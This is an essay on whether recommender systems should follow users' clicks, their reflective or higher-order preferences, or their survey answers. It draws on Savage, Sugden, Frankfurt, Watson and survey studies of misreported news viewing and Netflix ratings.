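Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. He then laid out the gambles as payoffs on 100 numbered tickets and saw that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either decision, because gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on them, as do gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. His pair of preferences therefore violated his own theory of rational choice.

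He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he seemed to have corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues read Savage as having consulted one more inclination, felt surer of it than of the others, and let it decide. They see nothing wrong with that, but no reason to think it led him to the uniquely correct answer. The preference he ended with was his own, but that doesn't mean he had held it all along. Similarly, a person may think for a weekend and come away with a firm wish for more history, but that doesn't mean they never really wanted gossip.

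Infante and colleagues suggest calling much purification "regularisation". It resembles mapping unemployment, where an economist has to assign each job seeker one address, including people who have two homes or none. This is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the assigned address for a hidden truth about the person. Lyngs and colleagues give a similar example from computing. In the 1960s Warren Teitelman promoted "Do What I Mean", a philosophy under which computers would correct users' faulty instructions. Critics said his systems did what Teitelman meant rather than what the user meant.

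### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's own proposal doesn't rely on true preferences. Under his "opportunity criterion", people become better off when they keep all the options they had and gain others, whatever they then choose (as explained in Thoma 2021, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*). On this view, if someone chooses cake on Tuesday and fruit on Wednesday, both choices are their own, and there is no truer preference for a planner to protect. Infante and colleagues add that citizens may know their choices shift with context and still want public officials to respect those choices.

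Sugden's criterion conflicts with the model of Anwar and colleagues. In their example, the extra cat video leaves the user worse off, but by Sugden's criterion the user is better off because they have one more option. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as a gain.

The criterion is also of little use for ranking a feed. Putting the history clip above the gossip clip leaves both in the app, and Thoma notes that Sugden offers no way to compare two sets of options unless one contains the other. Time limits are also awkward for the criterion, because a person who sets one uses an option today to remove another tomorrow.

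### Purification without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the targets of the critique, replied that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes his example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and regrets each one straight afterwards. Her concern, her regret and the known effects of sugar are ordinary facts, and Hausman thinks they are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

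Infante and colleagues answered in *On the Econ within* (2016) by retelling the story without the word "binge". Their Joe values his health and appearance but also small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity as well as resolve. He chooses the cake in the cafeteria, then deeply regrets it when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror. Yet if he had reached the till without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

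Both stories are believable because they describe different kinds of people. Hausman's woman has one settled aim and acts against it, while Joe has several aims and balances them differently from day to day. A platform's users include both kinds, and their logs could look identical.

Thoma accepts much of the critique. She argues that advocates of purification face a dilemma. If purified preferences are real states of mind that a person fails to act on, then everyone whose choices vary with context is acting against their better judgement, which isn't credible. If they are only what the person would want under better conditions, they may not be that person's preferences. Someone who knew every published fact might no longer want to read or learn, but we can't infer from this what an ignorant person wants to read now.

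Her solution starts with people's desires for features of the options, such as taste, health and low cost, which they combine into a preference when they have to choose. Since these desires may be too vague to fix a single ranking, she defends a cautious rule by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The rule excludes choices that clearly come from a misunderstanding, such as a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoiding mince pies because he thinks they contain meat. It then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule leaves their ranking undecided.

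By this rule, a user who picks history on some evenings and gossip on others, without any misunderstanding, has no determinate ranking of the two. A clip that the user never picks over either ranks below both. Thoma's rule would therefore protect people from misleading thumbnails but would not settle whether a platform should favour Sunday's request or Thursday's viewing. She acknowledges that the rule still permits some paternalism, since others may correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want.

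Beck tries to keep more of purification by using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they arose. If you intend to stay healthy, believe that this means choosing fruit, and believe the choice is up to you, rationality requires you to intend to choose fruit. Beck defines purified preferences as those you would have if you met all such requirements but were otherwise as much like yourself as possible. He compares purification to tidying a room, which can be done without assuming that a perfect reasoner lived in it.

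Beck admits that there may be several ways to make a person's attitudes consistent. The woman who eats cake could choose fruit instead, or she could give up her intention to stay healthy. Each option takes a single change, so Beck would decide between them using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health is generally good. These beliefs would not overrule someone who consistently prefers cake and whose attitudes already fit together.

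Beck's tiebreaker is much weaker for a feed. A person who intends to spend evenings on history but watches gossip can also become consistent in two ways, but there is no comparable agreement that history does people more good, so the platform would have to rely on its own belief that it does. Beck also concedes that the preference a person would settle on can change, since choosing cake once more may cement the preference for it. A recommender that responds to each choice by offering more of the same makes this more likely.

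### The same objection to clicks

A modest part of the critique still holds after these replies. Thoma and Beck both allow that a person's attitudes may not determine a single ranking. A platform therefore needs evidence of a mistake in the particular case before it treats either Sunday's request or Thursday's viewing as the true preference and the other as an error.

Such evidence exists for some choices. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy. A reader who opens an article because of a misleading headline is in a similar position. A person who has set a binding time limit has told the platform about a conflict, so nobody has to infer it from a theory of ideal reasoning.

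The same reasoning counts against the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they prefer. If Joe's choice depends on what is at the front of the counter, it doesn't reveal a fixed preference for cake. A feed is like a counter that the company rearranges for each customer, partly based on what earlier arrangements led them to take. Someone who watches the gossip clip at the top of the list might have watched the history clip if it had been there instead. Sugden's respect for people's choices doesn't entitle a company to arrange its feed for the most clicks and then use those clicks to justify the arrangement.

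The usual justification for recommender systems is that they estimate what users prefer and use the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. This assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and call for an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundations. Reformers need such an account as much as defenders of clicks do, because without one they cannot show that survey answers are a better guide to welfare than clicks.

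*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which deals with suggestions about where to go and how to get there, warns that recommenders built on revealed preferences inherit people's biases and may amplify them through feedback loops. It proposes that when a recommendation may well leave the user worse off, the system should either suggest something safer or suggest nothing and let the user choose unaided. A video app could do something similar by turning off autoplay and showing a search box. But if it shows a feed at all, it has to put either the gossip or the history first.

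## Whether a desire about a desire has more authority

A platform that puts the history clip first can defend its choice by saying that the user wants to want history. This defence assumes that a desire about a desire has more authority than an ordinary one. The case of the unwilling addict seems to support this assumption, because almost everyone agrees that he identifies with his wish to refrain and not with his craving. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what explains that agreement. The simplest explanation is that the addict has a higher-order desire that favours refraining, but this explanation is hard to defend.

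### The regress

On a simple reading of Frankfurt, a desire is fully mine when I have a further desire that endorses it.

1. A desire is a person's own, in the sense that gives it authority, only if one of their higher-order desires endorses it.
2. A higher-order desire can pass on authority only if it is itself the person's own.
3. A second-order desire therefore needs the endorsement of a third-order desire, which needs the endorsement of a fourth-order desire, and so on.
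4. This series either never ends or stops at a desire that no higher desire endorses.
5. If it never ends, nobody has a desire of their own, because nobody has infinitely many desires.
6. If it stops, the last desire may lack authority, and then it has none to pass down. Or it gets its authority from some other source, and then step 1 is false.

Anyone who believes that people have desires of their own must give up step 1 or step 2. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* shows why step 2 is attractive. If a hypnotist interferes with someone's second-order desires, the fact that the person wants to have a desire shouldn't make it more truly their own.

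But step 2 may be too demanding. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), which defends Frankfurt's hierarchy, suggests in a note that autonomy may have to develop from foundations that are not autonomous. Every adult was once a child with desires they had never approved. A philosopher who rejects step 2 for this reason still has to explain which unapproved desires can serve as foundations, since the desires the hypnotist implanted cannot.

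### One more contender

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) makes a related objection that doesn't depend on an endless series. Watson pointed out that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding one to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person might have such a desire and not care whether it prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire prevails. Thalberg's *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978) also makes this complaint, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as a charge that higher versions of the self are given priority without justification.

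Even if people could form desires of only two orders, which would prevent a regress, we could still ask why the desire about a desire should prevail. A book review isn't more reliable than a book just because it is about the book. Wanting to have a mental state doesn't seem to be what makes it one's own in other cases either. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) finds it unpromising to suppose that a belief is someone's own because they want to have it.

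The two objections also call for different answers. A philosopher could stop the regress by declaring that no desire above the second order counts, but would then have to justify that limit. If a desire gets its authority from something other than its order, the series can stop at any desire that has that other feature.

### Three questions and three feeds

Survey writers face this problem in practice. Ruth, an imaginary user, wants to watch celebrity clips, which is a first-order desire. She thinks they are a waste of her mind and wishes she didn't want them, which is a second-order desire. Lately she has noticed how much of each evening she spends scolding herself, and she wants to stop judging herself for what she enjoys. This is a third-order desire because it is a wish to be rid of her own disapproval.

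In a hypothetical example, a platform asks a viewer to rate three clips from 1 to 5 on each of three questions. The clips are some celebrity gossip, a history clip and a talk on how to give up trashy television.

| Question | Gossip | History | Talk | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you want to watch this now? | 5 | 3 | 2 | Gossip, history, talk |
| How much do you want to be someone who wants to watch this? | 1 | 4 | 5 | Talk, history, gossip |
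| How well does this fit your wish to stop judging yourself? | 4 | 5 | 1 | History, gossip, talk |

The talk does badly on the last question because it would give Ruth more to reproach herself for. Gossip still makes her feel a little guilty, but history doesn't. She can give all nine ratings sincerely within a minute.

If the company follows Ruth's highest-order answer, her feed will depend on how many questions somebody decided to ask. She gets the talk after two questions and history after three.

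Adding up the ratings puts history first with 12 points, against 10 for gossip and 8 for the talk. But that sum weights the three questions equally, and nothing in Ruth's answers supports doing so. If the first question counts three times as much as each of the others, gossip beats history by 20 to 18. If the second counts six times as much as each of the others, the talk beats history by 33 to 32. The company could ask Ruth how to weight her answers, but her reply would be another preference, about the other three, and she might have mixed feelings about it too.

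Watching what she does wouldn't settle the matter because, as Brown pointed out, behaviour doesn't show which desires a person endorses. Asking her may not settle it either. Wakeman's *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* cites psychological research indicating that people can't observe their own mental processes by introspection.

### Frankfurt's three answers

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that the series of higher orders of desire has no theoretical limit and that only common sense and perhaps fatigue keep people from climbing it obsessively. He thought a person could end it with a decisive commitment. For example, someone may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work. If a friend asks whether they really want to want this, they can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because in making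 the commitment they decided that no higher question remained.

Watson called it arbitrary to appeal to a person's commitment to a desire if commitment means only that the person refuses to consider desires of a still higher order. He added that if commitment does give a desire authority, orders of desire are irrelevant, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment is also of little use to Ruth. He accepted that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires can leave a person with no preference about which desire should move them. Ruth, who half disowns her own disapproval, may be close to this. The theory therefore helps a platform least with the users whose wishes are hardest to interpret. The platform can record acts that look decisive, such as blocking every celebrity account, but people do this in a fit of disgust as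 well as after making a firm decision.

Frankfurt came to think that he had expressed himself badly. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows his two later attempts to express his view. In the first, Frankfurt compares reflection on one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures several times can stop without being arbitrary once the results agree and there's no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, someone who finds no conflict or doubt about a desire can stop reflecting and make the desire their own by a wholehearted decision. They may be mistaken, but that risk comes with ending any deliberation.

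The comparison with checking a sum explains why it can be sensible to stop reflecting, but not where the authority comes from. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anybody checks it, so getting the same total repeatedly is evidence that it is correct. Repeated approval of a desire shows that the approval is stable, but it is less clear what further fact it could be evidence of.

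People can also be wholehearted about something they have merely absorbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and treats her own interests as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to have no doubts about her role, so by Frankfurt's standard her deference is autonomous. Many feminist philosophers reject that conclusion.

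According to Peeters, David Velleman objected that the ideal of wholeheartedness may itself make people unhappy. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought he fell ill from trying to disown the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt prescribes for mixed feelings. Frankfurt replied that repression makes a desire unconscious, whereas a person can disown a desire while remaining fully aware of it. That distinction is fair, but it may not help Ruth, who is fully aware of her taste for gossip and is still miserable about it.

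A platform could look for wholeheartedness by asking a user the same question on several days. Conflicting answers would be evidence against wholeheartedness, but consistent answers would prove little, because a user could also give them by ticking the same box each time without reading the question.

In a 1992 essay, Frankfurt dropped the requirement of a decision and held that a person identifies with a desire by being satisfied with it. He defined satisfaction as the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the condition of one's mind. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so nothing has to endorse it, and the regress ends. Christian Rostbøll objects that the free person, on this account, comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton.

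Satisfaction is even harder to detect than commitment, because the recommender would have to detect an absence. It can record only that a user has left the settings alone, as most users do. Some are content with their feed, while others have given up on it or don't know that the controls exist. A company that took their inaction for satisfaction would have an excuse to keep engagement ranking for nearly everyone.

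### Values and policies

Watson attributes authority to a person's values rather than to their desires about other desires. He distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, as those of a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

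Values in this sense are mainly about what to do. Someone deciding how to spend the evening usually starts by asking which activity is most worthwhile, not which of their desires they would like to act on. If they judge that reading is most worthwhile, they will also want their desire to read to prevail. That second-order desire follows from the judgement and has no authority apart from it.

Watson argues that the judgement has authority because nobody can stand back from all of their values at once. A person can reject one value only from the standpoint of others, and a value that they sincerely reject is no longer theirs. This explains how the series can stop without a highest level. It doesn't guarantee that everyone has one consistent standpoint, and Watson concedes that some conflicts have no resolution. He also calls it "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent plan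 of life.

The worry about absorbed standards also applies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Paul Benson's case of an eighteen-year-old student who has many friends and does excellent work, but feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. If she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she treats them as her own ends, it is doubtful that her valuing them makes them genuinely hers.

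Watson warned that his distinction is hard to draw in behavioural terms, because people also try to get what they value. A log of Ruth's viewing would therefore not separate her values from her cravings. But a user can probably report a judgement of worth more easily than a desire about a desire. When Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time, it comes close to asking for a value in Watson's sense, and users can answer without having any opinion about their own desires.

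Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, gives the decisive role to plans, especially what he calls self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains the appeal of this approach. Plans help make a person more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to consult them when asking which motives the person supports. Ruth's disapproval of her curiosity about celebrities has become part of how she runs her life if she has resolved to ignore that curiosity on working nights, but not if she merely winces at each clip.

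Policies can become outdated. Someone may still follow a rule they made at twenty because they have never reconsidered it, and how long they have followed it doesn't show that it suits them now. The student with the beauty routine presumably has policies too.

For a recommender, however, policies are the easiest of these stopping points to work with. A user can state one in a sentence, with exceptions and an end date. The company can store it, apply it and notice when the user changes it, but won't know how much thought the user gave it.

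Other philosophers care less about where the series stops than about how a desire came about. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls their answers to the regress procedural, in contrast to the structural answers of Frankfurt and Bratman. In John Christman's version, a desire is authentic if the person paid attention while it developed and didn't resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. A platform has unusually good records of part of this history. It can check whether Ruth searched for celebrity clips in her first week or began watching them only after months of finding them at the top of her feed, but it has no record of whether she would have resisted if she had noticed the desire developing.

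### When the less reflective desire is the better guide

Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986) challenges the authority of higher-order desires by arguing that they may be the more socialised ones. People learn from parents, schools and advertisements what they ought to want, and those lessons may persist as disapproval of what they do want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) cites her for the point that oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements just as much as their everyday decisions. For example, a woman who grew up believing that a good wife has no ambitions of her own might persistently want a career and be ashamed of wanting it. Her wish for a career may express more of who she is than her shame does.

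Watson describes a similar case. A person brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may stay averse to it even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. They may still call divorce wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, without valuing their marriage at all. Ruth's contempt for gossip could be a considered view about how to spend a life, or it could be left over from a household where everyone sneered at celebrity magazines. Either way, she would say in a survey that she wishes she didn't like the clips.

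According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman proposed that people integrate desires of different orders instead of arranging them in a pyramid. Under that model, Ruth has to reconcile her disapproval and her tastes without giving either priority. Friedman did not infer that impulses are the true self. In 2003 she still held that people act autonomously when they act on wants they have endorsed after reflecting on themselves.

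In Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's considered judgement is that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but he protects him instead. Nomy Arpaly (2003), in *Unprincipled virtue*, calls this inverse akrasia, which is doing the right thing against one's better judgement. She argues that Huck deserves praise because he responds to the features of the situation that make it right to help Jim, although he never endorses his motive on reflection. A review of the book in Metapsychology adds that for Arpaly it can also be rational to act against one's best judgement, as seems true when ignorance or bias has shaped that judgement.

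*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* replies that Arpaly confuses unreflective responses with an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. On this reading, Huck may have begun to hold a better principle than the one he would state. His stated judgement is the worse guide on either account.

The example applies only in part to feeds. Huck's judgement is wrong because slavery is wrong, but no fact that clear settles whether a viewer should watch gossip or history. Arpaly also credits Huck for what he responds to, not simply for following an impulse, and a viewer on autoplay may be responding to very little. But a conflict between judgement and inclination doesn't by itself show which is mistaken. A woman who believes that a serious citizen should watch every war report, but keeps turning them off, may have noticed that the reports exhaust her and help nobody, which her principle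 doesn't take into account.

Beck's point that people can become consistent in more than one way also applies to higher-order desires. Ruth might learn to prefer history, or she might stop despising gossip. *It's Easy Being Free* argues that revising the second-order volition is sometimes more rational. Either change would satisfy Frankfurt's original test, so the test gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

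### Asking users for their meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommenders to learn users' meta-preferences, meaning what users think of their own preferences. They worry mainly that recommenders change people's tastes while trying to learn them. An earlier proposal would penalise a recommender for causing "unnatural" changes, those that would not have happened if the user had seen random items. Ashton and Franklin object that some people are glad when a recommender changes their taste. They think only a person's meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

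They distinguish four combinations:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

They also distinguish people's attitudes to their present tastes from their wishes about future ones. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that could predict how an item would affect its user's preferences could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and treat the viewing behind that inference as an anomaly if they say it is wrong.

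None of this answers the regress objection. Ashton and Franklin accept in a footnote that meta-preferences can exist at arbitrarily high levels, but they give no rule for resolving conflicts between levels. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. Stability makes a preference more useful for planning next month's recommendations, but it doesn't give the preference authority, since prejudices are stable too.

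They also concede that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences so that users approve of changes to all their other preferences. To prevent this, a platform would need to know how users want their meta-preferences to change, which is a preference one level up.

The proposal works better if its purpose is consent. A surgeon asks whether a patient agrees to an operation, but not whether the patient wants to be the sort of person who agrees. The surgeon asks more only if there is a specific reason for doubt, such as a relative who seems to be pressuring the patient. A platform could treat permission to broaden someone's tastes in the same way.

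Ashton and Franklin add that someone who has a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it, so Ruth's low rating for gossip on the second question doesn't necessarily mean she wants gossip taken away.

### What remains of the priority claim

The regress defeats the claim that a desire takes priority just because it is about another desire, but reflective preferences could still take priority for other reasons. A reformer can drop step 1 and argue that Ruth's disapproval should count for more because it expresses what she thinks worthwhile, or because she has made a rule of it and kept the rule for a year. These claims about Ruth may be false. If they are true of her taste for gossip instead, then by the same reasoning that taste should count for more.

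Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. They also deny that ideal reflection is a neutral way to settle such conflicts. Preferring the choices one would make under ideal conditions is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Critics of the idea of an inner rational agent would agree that no neutral standard is available.

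The regress argument gives little support to ranking by clicks. If a second-order desire is just one more competing desire, so is the desire behind a click, and being first-order gives it no special authority.

An explicit request gives a platform a firmer reason to act than the order of the desire behind it. A waiter brings the soup a customer orders without asking whether she wants to want it. If Ruth types "fewer celebrity clips", she is telling the platform what to show her, and it has a reason to comply whether she is expressing a value, a policy or a mood. She can withdraw the request when she likes. A click is also a choice, but it selects one clip and doesn't settle what she will want tomorrow. If the platform demotes gossip only because Ruth once said in a survey that she wished she were a different sort of person, it is acting on a request she never made.

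## Whether survey answers report what people want on reflection

Ruth is imaginary, so her ratings are sincere by assumption. A platform that asks real people the same questions needs some reason to think their answers match what they want. Reformers who claim no special authority for second-order desires also face this problem, because a feed can follow users' values or policies only if somebody finds out what those are, usually by asking.

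### Three ways an answer can mislead

A user might give celebrity clips 1 out of 5 when a survey asks whether she wants to be someone who wants to watch them. She may score them low because she is embarrassed to admit to the company, a researcher or a friend reading over her shoulder that she likes them. This is social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good to others.

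A respondent with aspiration bias replies as the person she hopes to be, even when she is confident that nobody will ever see her answer. She may believe that answer, unlike a respondent who knows what she wants and hides it.

She may also have had no view until the question appeared. She has watched such clips for years without wondering whether she wanted to want them, and now she has a few seconds to decide. Her answer of 1 is a real opinion, but she has only just formed it and may no longer hold it by the evening.

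The company records the same answer in all three cases. A promise of anonymity would help only in the first, because it removes the audience. In the second, the user is her own audience, and in the third, she had nothing to hide.

### How small errors reverse a ranking

An example shows how much damage these errors can do. Suppose 40 percent of a platform's users want news and 50 percent want celebrity clips. When a survey asks about both, 20 percent of the users who don't want news say they do, and 30 percent of those who want celebrity clips say they don't.

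| | News | Celebrity clips |
|---|---|---|
| Want it | 40% | 50% |
| Don't want it but claim to | +12% | 0 |
| Want it but deny it | 0 | −15% |
| **Say they want it** | **52%** | **35%** |

Misreporting turned a 10-point lead for celebrity clips into a 17-point deficit, even though most people answered both questions truthfully. Far less misreporting would also have reversed the order. If one in ten of each group misreported, news would lead celebrity clips by 46 percent to 45 percent.

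When people invent answers on the spot, the effect on the ranking depends on how they choose them. Suppose nobody misreports, but 30 percent of users have no view on either question and tick yes or no at random. Of the rest, 40 percent say yes to news and 50 percent to celebrity clips, as before. Overall, 43 percent then say yes to news and 50 percent to celebrity clips, so the gap narrows but the order is still right. If the people without a view instead pick whatever sounds respectable, and 80 percent of them say yes to news and 20 percent to celebrity clips, the overall figures become 52 and 41 percent, and the order flips again.

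A company that knew the rates of misreporting could correct the totals. It would subtract the 20 points from 52 and divide by 0.8, which gives 40, and divide 35 by 0.7, which gives 50. The corrected totals would be enough for choosing a new user's default feed. But the company still couldn't identify the 12 percent of respondents who asked for news without wanting it, which it would need to do to personalise their feeds.

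### What inflated the news audience

Actual misreporting can be much larger than in the example. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared two estimates of how many Americans watched the evening network news in 2000. One came from a large election survey that asked people how many days in the past week they had watched. The other came from Nielsen, a ratings company with meters on the television sets of about 5,000 households. Nielsen put the average weekday audience at 30 to 35 million. The survey answers implied 85 to 110 million for most of the year.

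The exaggeration also varied between groups. People aged 55 and over overstated their viewing about twofold, and people aged 18 to 34 more than eightfold. Prior concludes that an older respondent who reports three days has probably watched more newscasts than a younger one who reports five. A recommender that compared the two users' answers directly would wrongly rank the younger user as the heavier viewer.

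One possible explanation is that people might add a few days to impress the interviewer, since good citizens are expected to stay informed. Prior, in *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, tested this explanation with a method that hides each person's answer. He randomly divided respondents in a telephone survey into three groups. He asked the first group directly whether they had watched a television news programme the day before, and 66 percent said yes. The second group heard a list of four activities, such as having a cup of coffee and taking a shower, and said only how many they had done. The third group did the same, with watching the news added to the list.

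People in the third group didn't have to admit to skipping the news, because they told the interviewer only how many activities they had done. The average was 2.55 for the four-item list and 3.26 for the five-item list, and the difference of 0.71 implies that 71 percent had watched the news. If people had been exaggerating to impress the interviewer, this estimate would have been lower than the share who said they watched when asked directly, but it was slightly higher. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an exaggeration of a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one that tripled the audience.

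Another of Prior's experiments also suggests that people don't overstate their news viewing to look good. Before asking about network news, he told some respondents that many Americans watch it on a typical evening. This should have led people who wanted to look good to claim more viewing. But respondents who were told this reported, on average, 0.4 days a week less than the 2.6 days reported by those who were not. In a second survey, conducted online, the effect was smaller and not statistically clear, but again there was no sign of an increase.

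Prior attributes the overreporting to people who can't recall each newscast and wrongly infer from their interest in politics that they must watch often. A hint about how many others watch, which prompted respondents to compare themselves with other people, lowered the reports of politically interested college graduates by 24 to 55 percent.

These results rule out that respondents exaggerated to impress the interviewer, but not that they exaggerated because of how they see themselves. Someone who sincerely believes that she keeps up with the news will count it among yesterday's activities whether or not the interviewer can tell. In the reasoning that Prior describes, people fill a gap in memory with a general idea of themselves, which doesn't require vanity. But seeing oneself as someone who follows politics could just as easily lead a person to answer that she wants more political news.

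The news figures are also limited as evidence about preferences. A meter can check someone's answer to "How many days did you watch?" but not to "Would you like more news?", because a person who watched none last week could still correctly answer yes.

### Stated taste and the headlines people open

In *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (2013; published as a journal article in 2014), Trussler and Soroka compared the news tastes that about 100 students at McGill University in Montreal reported with the stories they chose to read. They told the students that the experiment would track their eye movements while they watched television news, and asked them first to read whatever they liked on a news page for a few minutes to calibrate the equipment. There was no eye-tracking equipment, and they used this cover story to see which stories the students opened when they thought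 nobody cared.

Each student saw 30 headlines about Canadian politics, drawn at random from 50, opened about three, and then answered a survey. Students who complained that the media were too negative about politics were no less likely than the others to open negative stories. Those who wanted less coverage of polls and political competition were no more likely to open stories about policy.

The paper offers only thin evidence that students preferred negative stories, though people often have this sort of finding in mind when they say that audiences claim to want good news but read bad news. By the paper's counts, students opened 141 of the 1,483 negative stories on offer, or 9.5 percent (the text gives 10.5), and 108 of the 1,275 positive ones, or 8.5 percent. They opened neutral stories most often. A statistical model that allowed for a story's position on the page and the reading time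 showed a preference for negative stories, but it was only weakly significant. Students also opened policy stories more often than stories about political strategy, contrary to what a cynical view of audiences would predict.

Trussler and Soroka also treated an opinion about journalism as a preference about one's own reading. Their survey asked whether the media are "too negative and cynical about politicians and politics". Someone can object to the general tone and still open a story about voter suppression because she considers it important. The question about horse-race coverage was better, since it asked what people would like to see. But with about three stories per student, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between answers and choices.

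Later studies make it less certain that people prefer bad news. Andersen and Shehata (2025), in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, ran a choice experiment over time with news about Swedish schools and found that people preferred positive stories. *The Paradox of Negative News* tracked participants as they used a realistic social media feed. They engaged more with negative news at first, but the difference faded after a few seconds. A platform that learned from the earliest clicks would have overestimated how much people wanted negative news. So when survey answers and clicks disagree, the clicks may be misleading.

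Trussler and Soroka's ruse is a point in favour of surveys. They used it because people may choose more respectably when they know that someone is recording their choices. Friends can sometimes see what a person "likes", so some of the behaviour that recommenders learn from is open to the same bias as an interview.

### Stars and thumbs

Netflix had large amounts of both ratings and viewing data when it replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in 2017. According to Variety, it had at one point held more than 10 billion star ratings, and over half its members had rated more than 50 titles. Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, told reporters that users gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watched the silly films more often. He said "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". Marie Claire's *The Way You Rate Movies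 on Netflix Is About to Change* quotes, from The Verge, his example of a person who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film ten times as often.

Ted Sanders had the same pattern in mind when he despaired of measuring alignment. It may not be aspiration bias, though it looks like it. A person who gives the documentary five stars and the comedy three may be accurately reporting that the documentary was better. Nobody asked her which one she wanted to watch on a Tuesday night. How often she watches documentaries is also a poor measure of their worth, since she may want only one harrowing documentary a month and still find it the best thing she sees on the service.

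In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix gave a different, official explanation for replacing stars with thumbs, which was that stars confused people. Stars on shopping and review sites feed into a public average, so many members did not understand that their stars on Netflix personalised their own suggestions. People saw thumbs as a way to teach the system their tastes. In tests, members gave three times as many ratings with thumbs as with stars.

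If members believed they were reviewing for the public, they had an audience and a reason to judge a film's merit instead of their own appetite for it. The switch to thumbs should have weakened both influences. We don't know whether it did, because Netflix announced how many more ratings it received but not whether they better predicted what people would be glad to have watched. Netflix still asked for ratings, but it gave behaviour more weight and replaced a question that many people had misunderstood with one that more of them would answer.

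### Reasons that do not predict choices

A study of AI help with writing emails shows a different way for questions to go wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 16 workplace scenarios. The scenarios varied in how urgent the email was, how much effort the reply would take, how important the sender was, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Then they ranked the four factors by importance.

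On average, participants ranked urgency first, narrowly ahead of effort. In their choices, however, effort mattered most and urgency made no overall difference. About 20 percent of the justifications they gave while choosing mentioned urgency, but 66 percent of participants mentioned it when looking back at the end.

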